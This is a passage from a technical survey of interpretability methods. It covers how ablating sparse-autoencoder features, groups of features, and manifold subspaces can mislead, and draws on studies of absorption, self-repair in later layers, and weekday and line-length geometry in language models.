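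The silent features in the good SAE had almost perfect directions, with cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored pairs of concepts at opposite ends of the same axis, and the SAE had learned one feature for each axis. Because the ReLU keeps only positive strengths, such a feature fires for one concept and stays at zero for its opposite, so ablating it on inputs that contain the opposite concept does nothing. The network was still sensitive to the direction. When Bal pushed the activation along it with the correct sign, the concept's output rose by 203 times the average movement of the other outputs in one case and 310 times in the other. In the degraded SAE, most of the original silent matches were silent because TopK selection sets every feature outside the k strongest to zero, and these features repeatedly fell outside that group.

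Before ablating a feature, a researcher can measure the share of inputs containing the concept on which the feature fires. If it fires on none of them, ablating it on those inputs can't show whether it matters.

When Munigety reworded the name prompts, the features still fired almost as strongly, but the average loss from ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. An ablation result on one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another, even if the feature fires on both.

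### Split and absorbed concepts

A dictionary can also divide a concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with two features for words beginning with L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. Ablating the capital-letter feature has no effect on lowercase words, so averaging over all words dilutes any effect it has on capitalized ones.

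To detect splitting, the researchers train a probe on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature makes the probe much better at recognising the concept, that feature covers cases the earlier ones miss. The test finds features that belong together but doesn't show why they do. They could be separate sub-concepts or, for instance, patches of a manifold.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the Gemma dictionaries, one feature fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". That word has its own feature, whose direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. The component is about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

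When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Ablating the general "starts with S" feature had none, because that feature was inactive. The "short" feature's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction and ablated only the remainder. Without this second test, the results would have suggested that the model spells "short" using a feature for that one word instead of its "starts with S" feature.

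The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn such features. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of "starts with S", so a dictionary with clean features needs both to reconstruct the activation:

d_short + d_S.

An SAE can activate one fewer feature by using this sum as the direction of its "short" feature and switching the general feature off whenever "short" appears. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower. In a toy experiment with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when the researchers made one feature occur only with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not reliably remove it.

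### What the reconstruction leaves out

The pattern may also be in the reconstruction error, e, which no feature ablation removes. A high reconstruction score does not rule this out. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that in the middle layers of many language models, a few extremely large values make activations vary mostly along one direction, the first principal component. This direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the models they examined. An SAE that reproduces it well scores highly even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

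If w is the share of variance along the leading direction and the SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside it ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the leading direction. Reporting the score with that direction removed makes this difference visible.

Variance is only a proxy for what the network uses. A more direct check is to run the network on the SAE's reconstruction, keeping every feature and removing only the error term e. If the behaviour deteriorates, e may have carried something the behaviour depends on, although an imperfect copy of the activation can also do damage just because it differs from the activations the network normally processes.

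The leading direction can also mislead in the opposite way, by producing a large ablation effect that reveals little about the network's concepts. An SAE may rebuild this direction from several features that also point partly in other directions, with those other parts cancelling out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation. Delisle and Tan removed only the parts outside the leading direction from the 50 features with the largest ablation effects, and this reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models. When they retrained the SAE from a different random start, 47 of the top 50 features in GPT-2 had no close counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features in the affected models. Retraining the SAE is therefore a useful check on a positive result.

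### Choosing which feature to remove

With tens of thousands of features to choose from, researchers usually draw up a shortlist, often the ones whose activity best predicts the behaviour. But a feature can predict an answer without contributing much to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example, selected after the main analysis, in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical link to the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though ablating the top feature moved the activation four times as far.

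The same paper compares two ways of predicting the effect of a single ablation across four models. Among cases with a nonzero effect, gradient estimates predicted the correct direction of change 91–97% of the time, while a linear probe did so only 17–35% of the time. The probe scored so low partly because it often predicted zero, which the comparison counts as wrong. It often predicted zero because it used only the feature's activation at the last position of the prompt, and many features fire only on earlier words.

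Tiwari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 16 features from the same dictionary:

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% |
| High on both of these lists | 12.1% |
| Closeness to the probe combined with activation strength | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The best set came close to the 18.1% from removing the whole probe direction. The dictionary therefore contained features whose removal produced most of the effect, and the weak result for the features closest to the probe was largely due to how features were selected. The size of the edit does not explain the differences, because removing the features closest to the probe took away more of the activation's length (13.9%) than removing the features high on both lists (5.7%).

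The poor result for gradients here is consistent with their success in predicting single ablations. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the slope alone, but ablating a feature that is hardly ever active changes little, however steep the slope. The successful predictions multiplied the slope by the change in activation. Even ranking by that product can place a feature too low if it sits on a plateau, where the local slope is close to zero.

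Ranking by selectivity has a similar weakness. In Munigety's experiment, the feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when "Sid" was the right answer as when it was the wrong one, but ablating it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19, and ablating it caused a drop of 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which is suggestive but based on very few cases. Before concluding from a shortlist that a dictionary contains no important features, a researcher can re-rank the features by estimated effect and ablate some from further down the original list.

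### Zero, the average or another input's value

An experimenter can remove what a feature contributes by replacing its strength z_i with another value r, which moves the activation by (r − z_i) d_i. Common choices for r are zero, the feature's average over a dataset, and its value on a different input.

Suppose a logit rises by 0.1 for every unit of a feature's strength. The table gives the change in the logit for three hypothetical features.

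| Feature | Strength here | Average | Strength on the other input | Set to zero | Set to average | Set to the other input's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, but active here | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Active almost everywhere | 10 | 9 | 11 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Rare and silent here | 0 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

When a rare feature is active on the test input, setting it to zero has practically the same effect as setting it to its average, because the average is close to zero. This holds only if the average comes from general text. In a set of questions about weekdays, a Monday feature might be active in one question out of seven, so its average would be a seventh of its usual strength when active.

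For a feature that is active almost everywhere, the result depends on the replacement value. Setting the feature to zero has a large effect because it removes a nearly constant contribution that later layers may depend on. Setting it to its average changes little because its strength is already close to that average. A researcher could correctly report both that the network depends on the feature and that the feature carries almost no information about the input. Such a feature is also rarely zero, so some of the damage from zeroing it may come from the unusual activation itself.

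A silent feature can change the output considerably only if it is given a value from another input. When Bal pushed the activation along the directions of the silent features in a toy network, the output changed in this way. Such a result is evidence about sufficiency, but it does not show that the network was using the feature on the original input.

Transplanting a value also requires a suitable second input, ideally one that differs from the first only in the concept under study. If both inputs mention Monday, the Monday feature may be equally strong in both. Swapping the values would then change nothing, even if the feature carried all the information about the day.

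## Removing groups of features, and how networks compensate

Removing several features together can distinguish a redundant group from one that the network doesn't use, which single-feature ablations cannot do. Removing a redundant group does much more damage than removing a similar random group, while removing an unused group does no more.

### Loss curves and control sets

Suppose a researcher removes the members of a group one after another and plots the loss against the number removed. If each feature adds its own share to the output, the loss grows steadily. If the features are redundant, the curve stays flat at first and then rises, as in the capped sum of eight features, where the first four removals don't change the loss. If the output depends on every member being present, the first removal causes the whole increase in loss. An experiment that tests only one set size gives a single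 point, and curves of all three shapes can pass through it.

The same curve for random sets shows how much damage removing that many features does in general. Even if the random features are active about as often and as strongly as the targets, removing the two sets can shift the activation by different distances. Nine contributions of length 1 add up to a shift of length 3 if they are perpendicular and 9 if they all point the same way. Removing a targeted set of related features can therefore move the activation further than removing a control set that matches it feature by feature.

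Another kind of control holds the size of the shift constant directly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks from a vision network with applying disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that are unrelated to what the blocks computed. The network's compensation for missing blocks depended on what those blocks computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

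### Features for learning from the prompt

Hoang and colleagues ran joint ablations on Gemma-2-2B using four tasks in which the prompt supplies the rule or the format (in-context learning). In the copying task, a random sequence of words appears twice, and during the second appearance the model must predict each next word from the first. In the word-content task, the prompt links sets of trigger words to labels, and the model must spot the triggers among distractors. The other two tasks are applying rules about made-up categories and translating single words.

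For each task, the researchers looked for features that fired at the last token in at least 90% of examples and did so consistently across templates and rules. Three SAEs for the same layer, each with about 65,000 features, yielded between 4 and 78 such features per task. The researchers removed each set at the last token, kept the reconstruction error, and counted how many answers stayed correct. They used only prompts that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%. The table gives the accuracy after each targeted ablation, with the average for twenty matched random sets in brackets.

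| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%), 5 features | 65.1% (95.7%), 5 features | 64.3% (95.8%), 4 features |
| Word content | 76.5% (93.4%), 25 features | 18.4% (93.6%), 9 features | 19.9% (94.7%), 14 features |
| Made-up rules | 71.3% (94.4%), 78 features | 47.1% (95.7%), 22 features | 17.9% (92.1%), 20 features |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%), 27 features | 72.9% (98.2%), 14 features | 66.0% (97.5%), 16 features |

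Removing the targeted sets lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all twelve combinations, with drops of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Removing nine TopK features cut accuracy on the word-content task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of nine left it at 93.6%. The general disturbance of losing nine active features cannot explain a gap that large.

The choice of SAE made a large difference, even with the same network, layer and task. Removing 25 ReLU features for word content left accuracy at 76.5%. A weak effect from removing features together may therefore mean that the dictionary spreads the relevant information over features that the selection rule missed.

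The experiment does not show how much each feature in a group contributes to the drop. Hoang and colleagues tested one set size per combination, and they note that the drops do not show that every feature is individually necessary. One dominant feature, nine features with modest effects that add up, or a redundant group could each produce the fall to 18.4%. The selection rule also favours features that are active on almost every prompt, and zeroing these can harm performance even if they carry little information about the particular answer. The control features fire about as often, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

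### How the dictionary shapes the curve

For the same network, the shape of the curve can depend on how researchers train the dictionary. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on the activations that DINOv2, an image network, produced for 10,000 short clips of people handling objects. A linear probe used the 6,144 SAE features to identify which of 174 actions a clip showed. The researchers set the features with the largest probe weights to zero and tested the probe again without retraining it.

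The standard SAE treats every patch of every frame separately. Temporal training adds a reward for using similar features at the same place in consecutive frames, and raster training adds one for using similar features in neighbouring patches. The table gives the probe's accuracy after removing the top features, with its accuracy after removing random features in brackets.

| Features removed | Standard | Temporal | Raster |
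|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 18.1% (19.2%) | 10.9% (20.4%) | 17.8% (19.3%) |
| 50 | 16.3% (19.2%) | 13.4% (20.1%) | 13.3% (19.3%) |
| 100 | 17.4% (19.2%) | 16.1% (19.9%) | 12.8% (18.5%) |
| 500 | 17.3% (18.7%) | 14.1% (17.4%) | 8.5% (14.9%) |

Temporal training concentrated the effect in so few features that removing ten of them reduced accuracy by nearly half. Raster training spread the effect over hundreds of features, and accuracy with the standard SAE never fell by more than 2.8 points.

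The temporal curve also partly reverses, since accuracy is higher without the top hundred features than without the top ten. Some features raise the probe's score for an action and others lower it, so removing more features can restore some of the lost accuracy. A researcher could have reported a loss of 9.3 points or 4.1 points, depending on how many features were removed.

These ablations change the probe's answer without changing DINOv2's own computation, so they show how a dictionary arranges information but not how the network uses it. For each training method, Dokme and Vishwanath also used the version most sensitive to ablation, so the losses are probably larger than typical.

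Feature splitting can also fill a dictionary with near-duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions exceeds 0.7, and finds more such pairs among the dominant features. A researcher can use the same criterion to find near-duplicates and add them to the set of features to ablate together.

Features can also have overlapping effects on later layers. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations in a network trained on single-cell data. In all 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, removing both features had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The median redundancy ratio was 0.74, where a ratio below 1 indicates overlap. A further test removed every combination of features within each of eight triplets, using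 200 cells per triplet, and the overlap increased with the third feature. These effects are changes in SAE features at a later layer, so effects on the network's final output may not overlap in the same way.

### Measuring whether effects add up

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, too many to test on every prompt. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, therefore test a random sample. For each prompt they take the K = 16 most active features at one layer and position, a set they call N. They keep the features in a subset S and jointly ablate the rest of N. The response g(S) is the value of a behavioural metric, such as a difference between two logits, when the network runs on from the edited activation. If the effects of the features simply add up, a first-order model predicts this response exactly:

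a(S) = θ_0 + Σ θ_i, summed over the features in S.

Here each feature has one fixed effect, θ_i, whichever others are present. The best first-order model is the one with the smallest mean squared error over all subsets. The SAE Additivity Residual is the share of the variation that this model leaves unexplained:

SAR_1 = mean of (g(S) − a(S))² / variance of g(S).

A value of 0 means that the effects are perfectly additive. Anything above 0 comes from interactions. For two features i and j, with some set S′ of the others present, the interaction is

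Δ_ij = g(S′ with i and j) − g(S′ with i) − g(S′ with j) + g(S′).

This is zero if adding j has the same effect with and without i. Ma and colleagues prove that if every feature has an even chance of being in S, the pairs contribute exactly

(1 / 16V) Σ (average of Δ_ij)², summed over all pairs,

to SAR_1, where V is the variance of g. Interactions among three or more features make up the rest, SAR_2.

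Suppose there are only two features, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour, so g is 0 with neither and 1 otherwise. Then Δ is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, V is 3/16, and SAR_1 is 1/3. If the behaviour needs both features, Δ is +1 and SAR_1 is again 1/3. Squaring Δ discards its sign, so a high residual indicates an interaction but does not distinguish redundant features from features that are all needed. The fit can still detect redundant features that single ablations miss. For the capped sum of eight features, it gives every feature an effect of 0.125 and leaves a residual of about 0.29.

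The main tests used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, including subject–verb agreement, factual recall and comparing numbers, for a total of 18 settings. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 384 subsets, fitted the model on 256 and tested it on the other 128. The median SAR_1 ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so the separate effects explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variation.

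Ma and colleagues then asked whether other ways of dividing up the same part of the activation would work as well. They applied random rotations that mix the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total and in the same subspace. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 0.0218 with the SAE features and 0.1196 with the rotated contributions. The SAE features had the lower median in all 18 settings, but only narrowly in two of them, comparing numbers in Mistral (0.0646 against 0.0656) and the name prompts in Gemma (0.0213 against 0.0240).

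The low residuals and the rotation result both favour treating features as units. The separate effects of the SAE features predict most of their joint effect, and predict it better than the separate effects of arbitrary mixtures do. If the network responded only to the subspace as a whole, the SAE's way of dividing it should have no advantage over a random one.

However, the comparison with rotations is not quite even. Keeping or removing an SAE feature leaves it at its original strength or at zero, whereas keeping half of the rotated contributions pushes about a third of the original features below zero or above their original strength. SAE features cannot be negative, so the rotated contributions' larger residual may come partly from putting the network into unnatural states.

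A low residual also has limited meaning. SAR_1 is a share of the variation that the 16 features cause, and that variation may be small. SAR_1 also does not measure information in the reconstruction error. The subsets keep eight features on average, and only about 0.2% of all subsets keep 14 or more. The fit therefore provides little information about the response close to the intact activation, where single ablations take place.

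The results also come from fairly late layers, where little computation remains. For copying in Mistral-7B, the residual was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24. In GPT-2 small, it fell from 0.30 at layer 4 to 0.01 at layer 10. The residual also fell with depth for the rotated contributions, so having less computation left probably explains part of the decline. Removing only half of each contribution made the effects more additive, lowering the residual in eight of the nine settings where the researchers tried this.

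Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pair terms with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms gave worse predictions in all 18, so the benefit came from the pairs and not just from a more flexible model.

Features interacted much more strongly when the researchers added them to steer a model. They took 16 published steering features from 16 different layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The unexplained share was 0.64 (SAR_1), and pair terms reduced it to 0.39. The interactions may be stronger partly because an addition at an early layer changes the activations that later additions act on.

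### Compensation by later layers

Some of a network's resilience to ablation comes from later parts of the network compensating for what was removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds straight to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the rest of the network respond.

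Removing a layer often lowered the predicted token's logit by far less than the layer's direct effect, which was the minimum drop expected. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer could promote the predicted token more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts cannot explain the effect.

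Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

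Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a scale S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the scale to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop that removing the head would otherwise cause. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they present this as a rough figure. The mechanism should matter less for a single sparse feature, because removing a contribution perpendicular to the rest of the final stream changes the scale by 2% only if that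 contribution is about a fifth as long as the whole stream.

Erasure neurons also cause repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often produced much of this effect, but the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

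More recent work questions whether components have to switch on after an ablation at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied true-or-false judgments in four language models. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step, they measured the contribution E of other directions downstream and fitted a straight line:

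E(λ) = own + γλ.

A direction with negative γ acts as a counterweight, which opposes the signal even in the intact network and weakens as the signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two other strengths, depending on the model. A smooth curve could also fit such data, but the result makes a sudden switch unlikely for these directions.

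Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. This need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite may not. The newer study covers only one task, and its units are neurons and other directions taken from the weights, not SAE features.

Other components do become more active after an ablation. On name prompts like those in Munigety's experiment, three attention heads in GPT-2 small help supply the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the right name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight known backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits, so their increased contribution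 had been keeping it up. Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left to reduce. Further removals should then increase the loss by more, so the loss curve could bend upwards even if the ten heads were not redundant with one another.

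Ablating features jointly reveals some of these mechanisms but misses others. If a counterweight cancels 70% of whatever the earlier features contribute, each single ablation shows 30% of that feature's direct effect, and a joint ablation shows 30% of their sum. The effects still add up, so SAR_1 can be zero despite strong self-repair. To measure the cancelled 70%, an experimenter has to freeze the later components as well. Joint ablation can reveal backups that take over only after a loss, because removing them along with the main components does more damage than the separate effects predict.

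McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect, as layers do. The overlapping effects in the single-cell network are consistent with a Hydra effect, but features that were redundant from the start would also produce them.

### When a joint ablation misleads

A set of features can be too small even if it includes every relevant feature at one layer, because the backups may lie in later layers. Backups are also hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component in the intact network may not distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main components first and rank the others by how much their ablation effects grow. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact network.

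To check that the result depended on which heads they removed, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original three in damage and depth. Removing these sets lowered the score to 40%, slightly below chance. Matching controls on damage is stricter than matching them on number, because it rules out the possibility that any equally harmful ablation would bring out the same backups.

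A set can also be too large to show which features matter. In the raster-trained video SAE, removing the top 500 features lowered accuracy by 10.8 points, while removing 500 random ones lowered it by 4.4. With still larger sets, the probe would fail whichever features were removed. The curve is most informative at set sizes where removing targeted features already lowers accuracy and removing random ones still has little effect.

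Comparisons with matched random sets can miss general damage. Features that are active on almost every prompt may support all of the model's predictions, so removing them would impair the task under study along with everything else. Testing the same ablation on unrelated text can reveal this. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name heads together with the eight documented backups, predictions on unrelated text changed by a KL divergence of 0.09. The figure was 0.14 with the eight heads their method ranked highest, and 0.86 with the next eight. A large loss on the name prompts after that last ablation would therefore be weak evidence that those heads have anything to do with names.

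## Evidence that patterns are carried by geometry

A group of features may be pieces of one curved shape, or manifold. Joint ablation is an awkward way to test whether the network uses that shape, because it treats the features as a collection of parts. Researchers who suspect a manifold usually move the activation along it instead and check whether the output changes in the order expected from the shape.

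### From a picture to an intervention

To find a manifold, a researcher varies one concept and keeps the rest of the text as similar as possible. Bhalla and colleagues wrote templates with a slot for an age, a temperature, a day or a colour, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations at layer 19. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the activations along the first few. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. Before applying PCA, many studies average the activations for each value of the concept, which removes much of the variation due to other words.

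A plot of activations arranged in a circle shows that they contain information about order, but not that later layers use it. Engels and colleagues found a weekday circle in GPT-2, yet the model answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and guessing would get about 7. To show that a model uses a circle, an experimenter has to change the position on it and get the answer that matches the new position.

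### Weekday circles

Engels and colleagues ran this test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which answered 31 and 29 of the 49 questions correctly. They fitted a linear map from the five leading PCA directions to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced. They then replaced the position of the day in the question with that of another day, and set everything in the activation outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.

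This tests sufficiency, because nothing outside the plane indicated which day the prompt had named. In the early layers, the replacement shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. In Mistral, the researchers also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended on the angle.

The circle was also present in the SAE's dictionary. Engels and colleagues had clustered features with similar decoder directions, and one cluster contained a plane with the weekdays in order. Replacing the position in that plane at layer 8 of Mistral put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they applied the two layer-8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the directly fitted circle had practically no effect.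 Features that might look dispensable one at a time can therefore jointly define a plane that controls the answer.

These experiments do not show whether the model uses the positions between the days. Mistral places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, but this again only describes the activations. Seven separate states arranged in a circle, as Gupta and colleagues propose, would also pass the replacement test.

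### Counting characters

A character count has many more values than a week has days, so it is a better test of a continuous shape. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model must track the number of characters since the last line break, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

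The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six PCA directions captured 95% of the variance in these averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Ten features from a dictionary related to an SAE covered the same curve. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two were usually active at a time. A reconstruction from these ten features alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

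Removing the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, so the ablation did not just damage the model in general. The researchers also changed the count directly, in a prompt where the line was 42 characters long and the next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average activation for a different count. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

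The weights are also evidence. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a line width slightly larger than itself. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. A count stored along a single direction could not support this mechanism, because a linear map can only stretch or shift a line. Yet a linear probe for the count had an R² of 0.985, so a nearly perfect linear readout is poor evidence that the model uses just one direction.

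*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines and develops a similar curve. Ablating the subspace for the count has no effect early in training but does more and more damage as the curve takes shape, which also fits this account.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, three PCA directions explained 96.8% of the variance in the average activations, and the averages formed a helix. Removing those three directions sharply increased the error in where the model broke lines, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The random control is weak because it was probably a much smaller edit. Three random dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional activation contain on average less than 0.1% of its squared length.

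### Moving along the curve in Llama 3.1 8B

If the shape matters, the route between two points should matter, not only the endpoints. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. For questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, they averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one answer to another, and with each of 50 points along the straight line between the same two answers.

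Along the curve, the model's probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this difference by fitting a second curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. They then averaged how far the outputs along each route were from that curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance between probability distributions.

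They also ran the test in reverse. They started from a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce those outputs, and measured how well those activations matched the activation curve.

| Concept | Distance from normal outputs: curve | Distance from normal outputs: straight line | Match to activation curve (R²): search | Match to activation curve (R²): straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
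| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved route kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal on average. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for activations that vary with the mean of the distribution a model is predicting. Wurgaft and colleagues extended the result to two dimensions by giving the model random walks over words on a five-by-five grid. Moving the activation along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed either the row or the column and left the other almost unchanged.

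The comparison favours the curve partly because of how the researchers built the curve. It runs from Monday to Thursday through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which produce those answers, while the straight line misses them. The curve would have the same advantage in a model with seven separate states. Comparing it with straight segments through the same averages would be a harder test, because the segments also visit every day in order but don't follow the curve between them. This objection applies less to the reverse search, because its target was a path of outputs. But layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where one would expect activations to resemble outputs anyway.

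Even a circle that affects the answer may suggest the wrong algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by adding six and eight to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning half a revolution around a circle of months. It computes the sum with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as in ordinary decimal addition, and uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for several such tasks. These features also form circles, but not the circle of months that a plot of the activations would suggest.

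Todd and colleagues used this finding to train the model. On month questions with offsets of up to 95, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.3% correctly. Training it to place the two inputs more exactly on the decimal circles, with no reward for correct answers, raised this to 73.3%. Training on the answers themselves gave 71.9%.

The researchers then copied only the improved positions on those circles from the trained model into the original one. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied a random subspace of the same size. In the line-breaking task, copying the improved helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 12.9, compared with 7.3 after training on the helix. For the month questions, copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement.

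Interventions on geometry can therefore give null results too, and these have as many explanations as null results from feature ablation. Training may have changed other directions that later layers need, or the original model may read the same information from somewhere else. In the line-breaking task, removing the helix hurts performance a lot but supplying a cleaner one helps little, so the helix seems to be necessary for the model's present performance but not sufficient for better performance.

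### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE can reconstruct a manifold well in quite different ways, and these determine what a feature ablation removes. Bhalla and colleagues call a manifold captured to precision ε if a fixed set S of at most k features reconstructs every point x on it:

‖x − Σ_i z_i(x) d_i‖ ≤ ε, summed over the features in S.

The limit k depends on the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold, so a curve in a plane should need only a few features. The same features represent the whole curve, and only their strengths change from point to point. Since a ReLU prevents negative strengths, two features can represent only the arc between their directions, and a circle centred on the origin needs at least three.

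In tiling, different features cover different regions, as with the ten counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms:

- **Shattering.** Distant points have almost no active features in common, so the features divide the manifold into separate patches.
- **Dilution.** The sets of active features overlap a good deal, but no small fixed group reconstructs the whole manifold.

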